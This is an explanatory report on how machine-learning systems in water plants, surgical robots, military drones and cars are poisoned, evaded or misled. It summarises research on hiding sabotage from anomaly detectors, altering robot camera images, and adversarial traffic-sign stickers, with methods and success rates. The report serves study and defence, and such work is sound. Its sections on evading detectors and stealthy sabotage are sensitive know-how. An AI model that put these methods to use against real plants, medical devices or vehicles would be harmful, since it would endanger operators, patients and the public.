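T is the ordinary training data, P the planted readings, A the readings of the planned attack and L the rebuilding error. The inner part is the operator's retraining, which produces the weights w*. In the outer part, the attacker chooses P so that the retrained detector rebuilds A with little error. Neither P nor the plant's normal readings may set off an alarm during this process.

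Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven SWaT attacks on water-level sensors, using detectors whose input sequences were 2 to 30 time steps long. A simple method moves the false signal towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. It succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, using between 1 and 39 planted sequences. A more elaborate method calculates how each planted reading would change the detector's weights, and it succeeded in 20 combinations.

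Earlier the same year, two of the researchers, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), had reported nearly the opposite in *Can't Boil This Frog*, where an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they considered relevant. The difference suggests that whether poisoning works depends heavily on the set-up. In the later study, each detector covered only three or four sensors and actuators, so few other readings could contradict the false one. The attacker also knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule, and nobody tried the method on a running plant.

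Halving the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made poisoning slower and sometimes impossible, and on SWaT the threshold could fall to 0.05 without adding false alarms. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder, and they lowered the average F1 only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. On an artificial signal, the attacker needed 62 planted sequences against two detectors with different sequence lengths running together, compared with 8 and 5 against the same detectors running alone. Poisoning can also spread through updates that many devices share.

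### False readings that fit the plant's physics

Evasion disguises an attack while it happens, without changing the training data. Erba and colleagues put their attacker between the PLCs and the SCADA system, the computers that collect readings from across a plant for its operators. The attacker sends false values to the operators and the detector, while the PLCs still receive the true ones.

The false sensor values have to agree with each other. If an attacker replays yesterday's water level while the flow meters report today's true flow, the reported level may rise while the meters show water draining. An attacker who can replay every sensor avoids this problem. On simulated data from a water network with 43 sensors, replaying all of them cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to zero. But when the attacker replayed fewer than 40, recall rose above 0.60, so trying to hide the attack made it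 easier to detect.

The researchers developed two methods for attackers who control only some of the readings. In one, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector finds the reading with the largest rebuilding error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats until the score drops below the threshold. On the 82-sensor WADI testbed, also in Singapore, altering four readings this way cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

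For the other method, the attacker needs to know only the detector's general type. The attacker records normal traffic and uses it to train a separate autoencoder, which turns abnormal readings into plausible ones in about 5 milliseconds. When the attacker controlled all 82 readings, this method cut the detector's recall on WADI to 0.31. It worked because the autoencoder and the detector had learned the same physical regularities. Even 16 hours of recorded traffic were enough for an effective attack.

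Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on WADI while they manipulated its equipment. Both methods concealed all five manipulations. In this test, however, the attacker could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the changes to the sensor values.

### "Baiting AI" and slow sabotage

An attacker may only need to delay messages, without falsifying any values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) delayed messages between a PLC and its valves and sensors by fractions of a second. Their testbed had two storage tanks feeding a mixing tank, with a Siemens PLC, an industrial firewall and five types of neural-network detector. Late messages make valves open and close at slightly wrong times, which spoils the mixture and wears out the equipment.

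Two reinforcement-learning programs carried out the attack. One chose when to interfere and for how long, and the other chose which messages to delay. Their shared reward was

$$R = \alpha D + \beta(1-C)$$

where D measures the disturbance, C measures how detectable the action is, and α and β set the balance between them. The researchers trained both programs in simulation before testing them on the equipment. A single program doing both jobs took about 1,200 training episodes instead of 450 and was much easier to detect.

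An aggressive version of the attack caused an average error of 9 percent in the process settings, and a slow version caused 3 percent. The detectors had caught 84 to 99 percent of attacks that delayed messages at random. Against the slow version, their recall depended on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall before retraining | Recall after retraining on such attacks |
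|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| General type and usual data preparation | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Everything, including weights and thresholds | 0.001 or less | 0.05 to 0.07 |

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector was still caught most of the time, but about half the alarms in those tests were false. Retraining helped most against an attacker with partial knowledge and did little against one with full knowledge. The best combination of defences reached an average recall of 0.52.

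A few of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the exact values may be unreliable. For one detector, the published precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall imply an F1 of 0.59, but the paper lists 0.0099. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to suit mixing, dosing and filtration, where natural variation hides small delays. Fast machinery and safety circuits would be harder targets, since a delay of milliseconds could be obvious. The paper did not test detectors based on fixed physical rules.

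### Does the attacker need to fool the detector?

To contaminate an archive, an attacker needs access to the stored data, though an exported copy on an office computer may be enough. Contamination weakens the detector but does not disturb the physical process, so the attacker still needs a separate way to do that.

The attacker in the gradual poisoning study can cause an overflow without poisoning the detector, because the PLC acts on the false water level whether or not an alarm sounds. Poisoning only removes the warning, and it requires the attacker to keep sending false readings while the detector is repeatedly retrained. Kravchik and colleagues point out that a long campaign gives operators more time to notice and that natural changes in the plant can undo the poisoning.

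Falsifying the data sent to the SCADA system hides damage but does not cause it. However, an attacker who can falsify that data may also be able to send commands directly, as may one who can send false readings to a learned controller, because Erba and colleagues note that many older industrial devices support neither authentication nor encryption.

The attacker in *Baiting AI* must control the PLC, or the remote unit that connects the PLC to the valves and sensors, or the link between the two. Such an attacker could probably halt production at once. Stealth is useful because wear and small mixing errors add up only while nobody investigates.

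Fooling the detector matters most for slow sabotage, because in a fast attack the intruder may finish before anyone responds to the alarm, or the alarm may not sound at all. In the live WADI test, the detector missed one of the five manipulations, which lasted ten minutes, even without any concealment.

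## What does machine learning do in medical robots and devices, and how have they been attacked?

Most machine learning in medical devices analyses images rather than controlling movement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the devices it has authorised that use artificial intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. It updated the list on September 4, 2026, according to its news page *CDRH New* (2026). The consultancy IntuitionLabs, in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), counted 1,614 entries in that version, of which 42 date from 2015 or earlier and 335 from 2025.

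About three quarters of the devices are classed as radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* puts the number at 1,094 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, and IntuitionLabs counted 135 of 181 for the first half of 2026. The class depends on which FDA panel led the review, so radiology includes MRI and ultrasound machines as well as programs that look for tumours. Devices under other panels include an Apple feature that warns users of high blood pressure.

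The list can miss devices because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Authorisation is also weaker evidence than it may sound. Of the 1,430 devices, 1,376 took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices in which only 1.6 percent reported data from a randomised trial. Makers eventually recalled 5.8 percent of the 691, mostly because of software defects. Some authorisations also include a preapproved plan for changing the model later.

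### Who moves the instrument?

Software that reads medical images gives its result to a doctor, who decides whether to act on it. An error can still lead to a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation. *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty* (Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues, 2026), an editorial by orthopaedic surgeons, reports that researchers have misled such software in experiments by manipulating the images. A falsified scan could also affect a robot if surgeons use the scan to plan an operation. The editorial calls this risk largely theoretical in joint replacement.

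Surgical robots in hospitals mostly follow a surgeon's hands. With the da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms reproduce the surgeon's movements. There were more than 11,000 da Vinci systems worldwide at the end of 2025 (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*). Robots for joint replacement instead keep the surgeon's tool within boundaries set in the surgical plan.

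A few surgical robots appear on the FDA's list, including the Mazor X and Moon Surgical's Maestro. Each entry gives only the device's name, maker and classification, so it is unclear from the list whether a learned model moves the arm or helps with something else, such as images or planning.

A device can also act on its own without machine learning. In a presentation on autonomous devices, the FDA cites insulin pumps that adjust the dose and heart implants that correct an abnormal rhythm. Engineers can program both to follow fixed rules.

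In experimental robots, a learned policy turns camera images directly into movements, so an attack on the model could move an instrument more directly than in other machines. Regulators are starting to prepare for more autonomous robots. On September 24, 2026, the FDA announced draft guidance on robotically assisted surgery and a workshop on robots that act autonomously or under remote control.

### Gallbladders and rabbit appendixes

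Autonomous surgery began with engineered planning. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021) describes STAR, a robot that sewed together sections of intestine in living pigs. STAR generated several surgical plans and carried out the one a person chose. STAR needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled setting, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

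In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced much of that engineering with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded human actions. A high-level policy chooses the next step and puts it into words, and a low-level policy turns those words and the camera images into movements. A person can also give the robot spoken corrections, such as telling it to move its left arm slightly. The training material included 17 hours of video of researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*.

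The robot succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. It also succeeded when the researchers moved its starting position or changed the tissue's appearance with blood-like dyes. It was slower than a human surgeon, however, and eight cases are few. A robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6 percent chance of eight successes in a row. The gallbladders were outside a living body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Axel Krieger, who led the work, called it a "proof of concept", and Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* lists a complete autonomous operation among the team's next goals.

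In a more recent experiment, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove the appendix from living rabbits. While a surgeon operated by hand, small sensors clipped to ordinary keyhole-surgery instruments recorded each instrument's angle and depth and whether its jaws were open. Four rabbits provided 849 usable recordings, and the researchers then tested the policy on four others.

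The policy uses the camera image and the position of each instrument to plan the next 16 small movements. The robot carries out three of them before the policy plans again. It completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument. The surgeon supervised and told the policy which phase of the operation it was in, because the model meant to recognise the phase failed with the test camera. Yee and colleagues therefore do not claim full autonomy.

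Before the animal tests, the researchers compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator. The versions that matched the surgeon's recorded movements most closely tended to behave less safely once they controlled the simulated robot. A small mistake in one movement changes the next image, so a policy can end up in situations that the recordings never covered. The depth sensor in an early version of the equipment also lagged about a third of a second behind events. When the researchers corrected the delays, the simulated robot lifted the appendix in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 19 percent without the correction.

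### Altering what a surgical policy sees

Jin and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and KTH in Stockholm, describe their study as the first of such attacks on learned surgical policies. They used a research version of the da Vinci robot to perform two simplified tasks. For debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, the robot picked a piece of foam off a soft, flesh-like surface and dropped it into a container. For suturing, it pushed a needle into artificial tissue with a raised wound. A skilled operator provided 80 demonstrations of the first task and 100 of the second.

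The researchers trained three types of policy on these demonstrations. ACT predicts a short series of movements at once. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into movements. π0 is a larger model that turns images and language into robot actions.

The attacker changes the digital image after the camera has captured it and before the policy receives it. The policy still receives the true positions of the robot's joints, and the attacker sends no commands to the arm. If i is the camera image, δ the change to it, p the joint positions and π the policy, the robot carries out

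$$a' = \pi(i+\delta,\; p)$$

instead of the action a that it would have chosen for the clean image.

A disruptive attack makes a′ as different from a as possible, in any direction. A steering attack has a particular error in view, such as lifting the needle too far. The attacker adds an offset b to the correct action and looks for the image change that minimises

$$\|a' - (a+b)\|^2$$

Steering is harder because both the direction and the size of the error have to be right.

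Jin and colleagues tried three ways of making the change in the image data, without touching the lamps in the room. The simplest adds the same faint pattern to every image. Another calculates a new pattern for each image as it arrives. The third uses a small neural network to alter each image so that the change looks like a natural variation in brightness or contrast.

The table gives averages over the three policies and both tasks, calculated from the published success rates. Each percentage represents 60 trials.

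| Change to the image | What the attacker must know | Time per image | Success under disruption | Success under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 72% without an attack | 72% without an attack |
| Random noise | Nothing | 0.1 milliseconds | 67% | Not tested |
| One fixed pattern | Training data and weights | 0.1 milliseconds | 28% | 33% |
| New pattern for each image | Weights and the current image | 84 milliseconds to 5.3 seconds | 0% | 3% |
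| Imitation of lighting changes | Training data, weights and the current image | 4 to 20 milliseconds | 0% | 2% |

Across all the attacks, success fell from 72 to 11 percent, so the 61 percent reduction that the paper reports is in percentage points. The whole study had 560 physical trials, some of which tested whether an attack made for one policy or task works on another.

Random noise did little harm, as expected, because its small changes do not all push the model's output the same way. Suturing was more vulnerable to attack than debridement because a slightly wrong angle can snap the needle or drive it through only one side of the wound. ACT and π0 often moved the gripper suddenly and much too far. Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle badly. The paper reports that disruption lowered π0's success rate by an average of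 67 percentage points, which cannot be right because π0 succeeded in only 60 percent of trials without an attack. The paper's tables imply a fall of 57 points.

The evidence for steering is much weaker than the low success rates suggest. The researchers measured how far the attack shifted the chosen joint in the intended direction, as a percentage of its normal action. The lighting-like attack shifted it by an average of 1.9 to 4.6 percent in debridement and less than 1 percent in suturing. At 4.6 percent, a planned turn of 2 degrees would become about 2.1 degrees. Calculating a new pattern for each image sometimes pushed the joint the wrong way. Small shifts can accumulate because each movement starts where the last one ended, and the paper shows examples of the arm gradually leaving its path. But in most of the failed steering trials, the attack seems to have disrupted the arm's movement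 rather than precisely directed it.

### What the attacker needed, and what foam cannot show

All three methods assume that the attacker can insert altered images into the robot's video and has the policy's weights or a good substitute for them. The attacker may not need to know the exact policy, because lighting-like changes developed with ACT also disrupted π0 on the suturing task. These changes worked much less well when the researchers moved them from debridement to suturing. The fixed pattern transferred poorly both between policies and between tasks.

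Speed is another obstacle, because calculating a pattern for Diffusion Policy took about five seconds per image, probably too slow for a robot that acts several times a second. The network that imitates lighting changes removes this problem, but its images differ more from the originals. The researchers judged visibility with a computed similarity score, which does not show whether a surgeon watching the screen would notice the changes.

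The trials do not show how often patients would be injured. A failed trial could mean that the robot dropped a piece of foam, and there was no surgeon to stop the robot, as there would be in an operation. But the tests may also miss some of the worst outcomes, because the soft artificial tissue has no blood vessels to tear. Even without an attack, the policies failed in more than a quarter of trials, which is far too often for use on patients. Their camera was mounted outside the work area, while a surgical robot would normally use an endoscope inside the body. Jin and colleagues left defences for later work.

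The rabbit experiment gives some idea of what a safeguard can do. Before the heated instrument could switch on, five conditions had to hold:

- The policy's request was strong enough.
- The policy made the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- Someone had armed the system.
- An operator's interlock allowed it.

The policy controls both its requests and the jaws, so an attacker who misled it might satisfy the first three conditions. The last two would still depend on people, but those conditions block only the heat, and a misdirected instrument can tear tissue without heat.

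### Attacks that need no model

*To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), by Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington, describes attacks on the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon controls over a network. The robot had no learned policy. The researchers interfered with the messages between the surgeon's controls and the robot, which let them change its movements or override the surgeon completely. They could also interrupt an operation by triggering the robot's emergency stop with a single malicious message.

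The people steering the Raven II were moving small blocks in a laboratory, so this experiment did not measure harm to patients either. Its findings apply mainly to remote surgery. A surgeon using a da Vinci usually sits in the same room as the patient, and a cable connects the console to the robot, so an outsider has much less opportunity to interfere. The researchers tested existing protections such as encryption, but these would not have stopped someone with access to the robot's own computer from changing its commands.

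On March 11, 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the internal Microsoft systems of Stryker, which makes orthopaedic implants and the Mako surgical robot. The disruption was worldwide and interfered with orders, manufacturing and shipping. Bagaria and colleagues, relying on the company's statements, report that the attack involved no ransomware or malware and did not affect surgical devices or patient data.

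The Mako stayed out of reach partly because it does not connect to a network. Staff carry encrypted surgical plans to it on a USB drive, and the robot checks them for errors and mismatches. The drive could still carry a falsified plan, and Bagaria and colleagues advise surgeons to verify the file before loading it. They consider it extremely unlikely that a cyberattack would directly alter an operation, but this is an editorial judgement that they did not test.

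Hospitals also need implants for surgery, so an attack on a supplier's office computers can affect surgery even when the robot works. The editorial recommends that hospitals plan for implant shortages but does not report how many operations, if any, the Stryker attack delayed. It does report that ransomware attacks on hospitals themselves have closed operating rooms, delayed care and disrupted access to records and scans.

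| Attack | Access needed | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images for a learned policy (Jin and colleagues) | The robot's video, plus the weights of the policy or a similar one | Failed tasks on foam and artificial tissue |
| Altered messages to the Raven II | The network between surgeon and robot | Changed movements and forced stops in a laboratory |
| Attack on Stryker | The company's office systems | Disrupted orders, production and deliveries |
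| Ransomware in hospitals | Hospital computers | Closed operating rooms and delayed care |

The attacks on ordinary computers require the least knowledge of robotics and are the only ones documented to have harmed patient care. As in a plant, an intruder who can alter the robot's input may be able to send false commands instead. Altering the video would be more useful to the intruder if the robot authenticates commands but not video.

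That route could become easier as researchers share more of their work. Yee and colleagues have released the recordings from their cadaver and live-animal sessions, which will help other groups build surgical policies. Jin and colleagues warn that such releases can also help attackers. They could use the recordings to train a substitute policy, but they would still need to get into the robot's video feed in the operating room.

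## How do missiles and drones use machine learning, and what can deceive it?

A drone films ground that the enemy controls, so the enemy can mislead it with an inflatable tank without hacking its computer or video feed.

Any guided weapon has to reach the right area, find a target there and steer into it. Engineers solved these problems long before machine learning by writing rules for the weapons to follow. An inertial navigation system estimates a weapon's position from its accelerations and rotations. Its errors add up over time, as Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Drone Swarm?* explains, so designers often add satellite signals to correct them. A heat-seeking missile steers towards a hot engine, and a radar-guided missile steers towards the radio waves that its target reflects. Other weapons fly to coordinates entered before launch.

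| Stage | Guidance without learning | What a learned model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation to the area | Motion sensors, satellite signals, fixed formulas for comparing terrain with stored pictures | Recognise landmarks and find them on a stored map |
| Search | A person watches the video, or sets the coordinates before launch | Pick out objects that resemble the types in its training data |
| Final approach | Steering by hand, or towards heat, radar reflections or coordinates | Keep a moving object in view and steer towards it |

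A weapon labelled "AI" may not contain a learned model. Tomahawk-type cruise missiles have compared the ground with stored pictures since the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes KrattWorks drones that do a similar job with a neural network, which can recognise a crossroads in a satellite image. When a Ukrainian ambassador said Russia was using AI to make its Shahed attack drones harder to jam, an unnamed Ukrainian military official described the new features as more conventional than they appeared.

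Target recognition has three steps, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The software detects an object, classifies it (as a vehicle or a person, for example) and tracks it. In many drones, a person still chooses the target. The pilot finds and marks a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the truck in view and steers the drone into it. Ukrainian forces call this last-mile guidance. A fully autonomous weapon chooses the target itself, so a classification error can determine what it hits.

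Missiles can use similar methods but fly much faster. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert expects AI mainly to help missiles stay on course and hit given coordinates when jamming affects their other systems.

### Why jamming moved guidance on board

Both armies in Ukraine rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by hand while watching live video. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or satellite signals, so the drone can't pick them out. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, so pilots often lose control during the final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Jamming reportedly stops at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article.

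A drone that locks on to a vehicle from outside the jammed zone can fly the rest of the way without commands. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said that a strike on an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without such help. Terrain matching similarly reduces the need for satellite signals.

Another solution is to connect the drone to its pilot with an optical fibre. Radio jamming does not affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

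### Hit rates and numbers in use

Developers often claim that AI-guided drones hit about 80 percent of their targets. This was still a prediction in 2024, when a Ukrainian official gave the figure to Reuters, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By March 2025 developers were claiming to have achieved it, but a National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology told Forbes that the results were mixed.

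Based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, CSIS gives a success rate of 70 to 80 percent with AI guidance and 10 to 20 percent without it. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of its figures imply a fivefold one. Highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30 to 50 percent of missions, so their rate would roughly double. CSIS counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, and such a hit may disable a tank without destroying it. Nobody has published a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with and without the software.

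Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only 10,000, or about 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) mentions a $50 million Pentagon deployment of Skynode S, a guidance computer for drones, but the budget does not show how many drones flew or what they hit.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale. This changed quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. One of the fixed-wing drones, the Hornet, can detect and track vehicles itself. An expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova,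 2026) said its developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used that many Hornets against targets in Russia in three months. The figure does not show how many hit their targets. AI was still much rarer in drones that shoot down other drones. *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* (Varenikova) reports that the manufacturer SkyFall claimed dozens of AI-assisted attacks on Shahed-type drones among thousands of interceptions.

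### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it chose its own exact target there, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a targeting system killing civilians.

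The investigators found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six drones emitted no radio signals. Some recovered drones contained unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. The investigators said they could read the stored terrain images and the code that listed which types of objects to attack.

This is fairly strong evidence that no pilot was steering, since a drone without a link cannot send pictures to a pilot. But it comes mostly from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but this identifies only the computer, not the software.

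The drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore probably a failure to avoid an obstacle. The crash provides little evidence of how well the model recognised propane tanks.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, though CSIS reserves the term for systems that can pursue goals in complex and unpredictable environments. The evidence for autonomy in missiles is weaker. Ukraine has reported that the Russian S-71M cruise missile contains a Jetson Orin computer, but this does not show whether the missile can choose a target.

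### Decoys, camouflage and unfamiliar scenes

CSIS says AI can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the main obstacles because they confuse both algorithms and people. It gives no test results for either claim. Whether AI can identify a decoy probably depends on the decoy and the sensor. A thermal camera, for example, can help show whether a vehicle has recently been running. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new footage because the other side keeps changing its disguises.

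Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It does not report whether the sheeting works. Printed patterns can fool image recognition, as the stickers on stop signs showed, but that experiment did not involve a weapon.

The clearest public example of a weapon losing its target is a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites the footage as a sign of technical trouble, but one video is not enough to establish the cause. Around the same time, an independent analysis suggested that Russia had switched the guidance feature off.

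Models also fail when a scene differs from their training data. The digital rights group EFF warned in a 2018 paper on military AI that image classifiers behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs and estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Fog, snow, darkness and dense city streets all make recognition harder. According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain the gap, but the manufacturer also called the technology "raw".

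People are harder to classify than vehicles. A developer at DevDroid, which makes remote-controlled machine guns, fears that AI could confuse Ukrainian soldiers with Russian ones because they may wear the same uniform, according to Digi24's *Dronele care vânează soldați*. DevDroid's guns can detect and follow people automatically, but the company has not enabled automatic firing.

False alarms are especially dangerous when a drone searches for targets by itself. As an invented example, suppose its camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. A model that recognises 90 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the others for military ones would flag 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. More than two thirds of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. The military analyst Rob Lee says target recognition in Russian drones and missiles often produces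 many false positives, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. He argues that nobody should use it without human involvement.

### Captured weapons and altered software

When a drone fails to explode, the enemy may recover the model on board. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned from the unencrypted computers which types of object the drones would attack, which helps in deciding what to protect. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software, and one widely used targeting system needs a PIN before each mission. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy a hardware design within weeks and that encryption makes software slower to copy. It does not describe any test of the encryption against a well-equipped laboratory.

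Knowledge from captured weapons can also go out of date. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence institute that dismantles Russian weapons estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its weapons again after two or three, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026).

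An attacker could tamper with the data used to train a weapon's model before launch. Some Ukrainian companies train their models on public footage, including material from social media, and dozens of companies use the same collection of interception videos. Corrupted footage in a shared collection could therefore affect many products. The Ukrainian military limits this risk by selecting some of the data itself and letting companies train models in a protected environment.

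EFF argued in 2018 that weapons that share code could share a weakness, so someone who found a way to take over one drone might be able to take over all of them. EFF did not test this on a weapon. The poisoning experiments on industrial alarms also cannot be used to estimate how corrupted footage would affect a drone's target recognition.

### Losing the ability to recall a weapon

An ordinary FPV drone usually crashes when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. While the link works, the pilot can call off the attack, for example if civilians appear. A drone that needs no link keeps flying under jamming, but if it has no receiver, its own side cannot stop it.

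Kyiv has separate electronic systems for disrupting satellite navigation and radio control. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in December 2026 that some Russian drones now keep looking for a target until they run out of fuel when jamming prevents them from identifying one. Others may strike without precise identification, so jamming might cause a drone to hit something else instead of crashing. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

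The argument for removing the control link is that an enemy can use it too, as the Raven II experiments showed. Forged commands cannot redirect a weapon that accepts none in flight, and false satellite signals need not mislead one that navigates by camera. Removing the link also helps protect drone pilots, who have become prime targets.

The argument is convincing for attacks during flight, but it does not cover software altered before launch. EFF pointed out that people far from the weapon may take longer to notice such tampering, and may be unable to fix it without a physical off-switch. Without a link to the weapon, they could not intervene even if they noticed.

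Some designs try to combine pilot control with resistance to jamming. One Ukrainian targeting system lets the pilot make small corrections after it has locked on, but the enemy can prevent this by jamming the link. Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control under jamming, but only as far as the cable reaches.

Like an artillery shell, a self-targeting drone cannot be recalled once people have lost contact with it. Some experts argue that weapons able to examine a target before striking could be safer than shells and unguided bombs. But the drone selects its final target without human control, whereas a gun crew chooses where to aim a shell. The drone's safety therefore depends on its error rate, which outsiders do not know.

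### What outsiders cannot know

Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS what technology their long-range drones use or how operators stay in contact with them during the final approach. Manufacturers publish success rates but not their records of failed missions. The public therefore cannot calculate how often AI-guided weapons strike the wrong target, or whether they do so more often than weapons piloted by humans.

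In drone footage, a box around a vehicle may mean that the software chose it as a target, or only that it highlighted the vehicle for a pilot, as Breaking Defense noted about footage from the Lancet-3. Military units also choose which videos to release, and they have little reason to publish misses. Wreckage is likely to be biased toward failures, because investigators recover the most intact computers from drones that failed to explode.

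## How can cars, home assistants and household robots be misled or taken over?

Outsiders know far more about how consumer products fail than about how weapons do, because researchers can rent a car or buy a robot vacuum. The most closely studied attacks on cars and home assistants mislead the machine learning model. Strangers have mostly gained access to household robots and toys through ordinary faults in logins and servers.

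### How a car reads a road sign

Many new cars recognise road signs with a camera behind the windscreen. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer this feature. The camera's pictures go to an object detector, a model that marks each thing it finds with a box, a label such as "stop sign" and a score between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes with low scores and shows the remaining signs on the dashboard. Some cars also react to the signs automatically.

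An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the camera's data but can change the sign. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign push its score below the threshold, so the car misses it. In an appearing attack, a poster makes the car detect a sign that isn't there. The pattern can be conspicuous, since drivers often see stickers and graffiti on signs, but it has to work from many distances and angles. Researchers therefore optimise it over many simulated views:

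$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(f_w(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the picture of the sign, δ is the pattern on the stickers, t is a random change in distance, angle or lighting, and E is the average over all such changes. The other letters mean the same as in the earlier formula for evasion attacks. A pattern that works well on average can still fail at some distances.

### From stop signs in the laboratory to cars on sale

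The stickers that made a model misread stop signs in 2018 came from a method called RP2. Other researchers introduced SIB in 2019 and FTE in 2022. All three methods use a substitute model to design a pattern, which usually works less often on other models. RP2's success rate was 63.5 percent on the model used to design the pattern and 18.9 percent on others. The rates were 60.5 and 46.1 percent for SIB, and 98.8 and 89.8 percent for FTE.

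Few researchers have tested attacks on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs. The FTE team tested one unnamed vehicle, and another group tested a Tesla in 2024.

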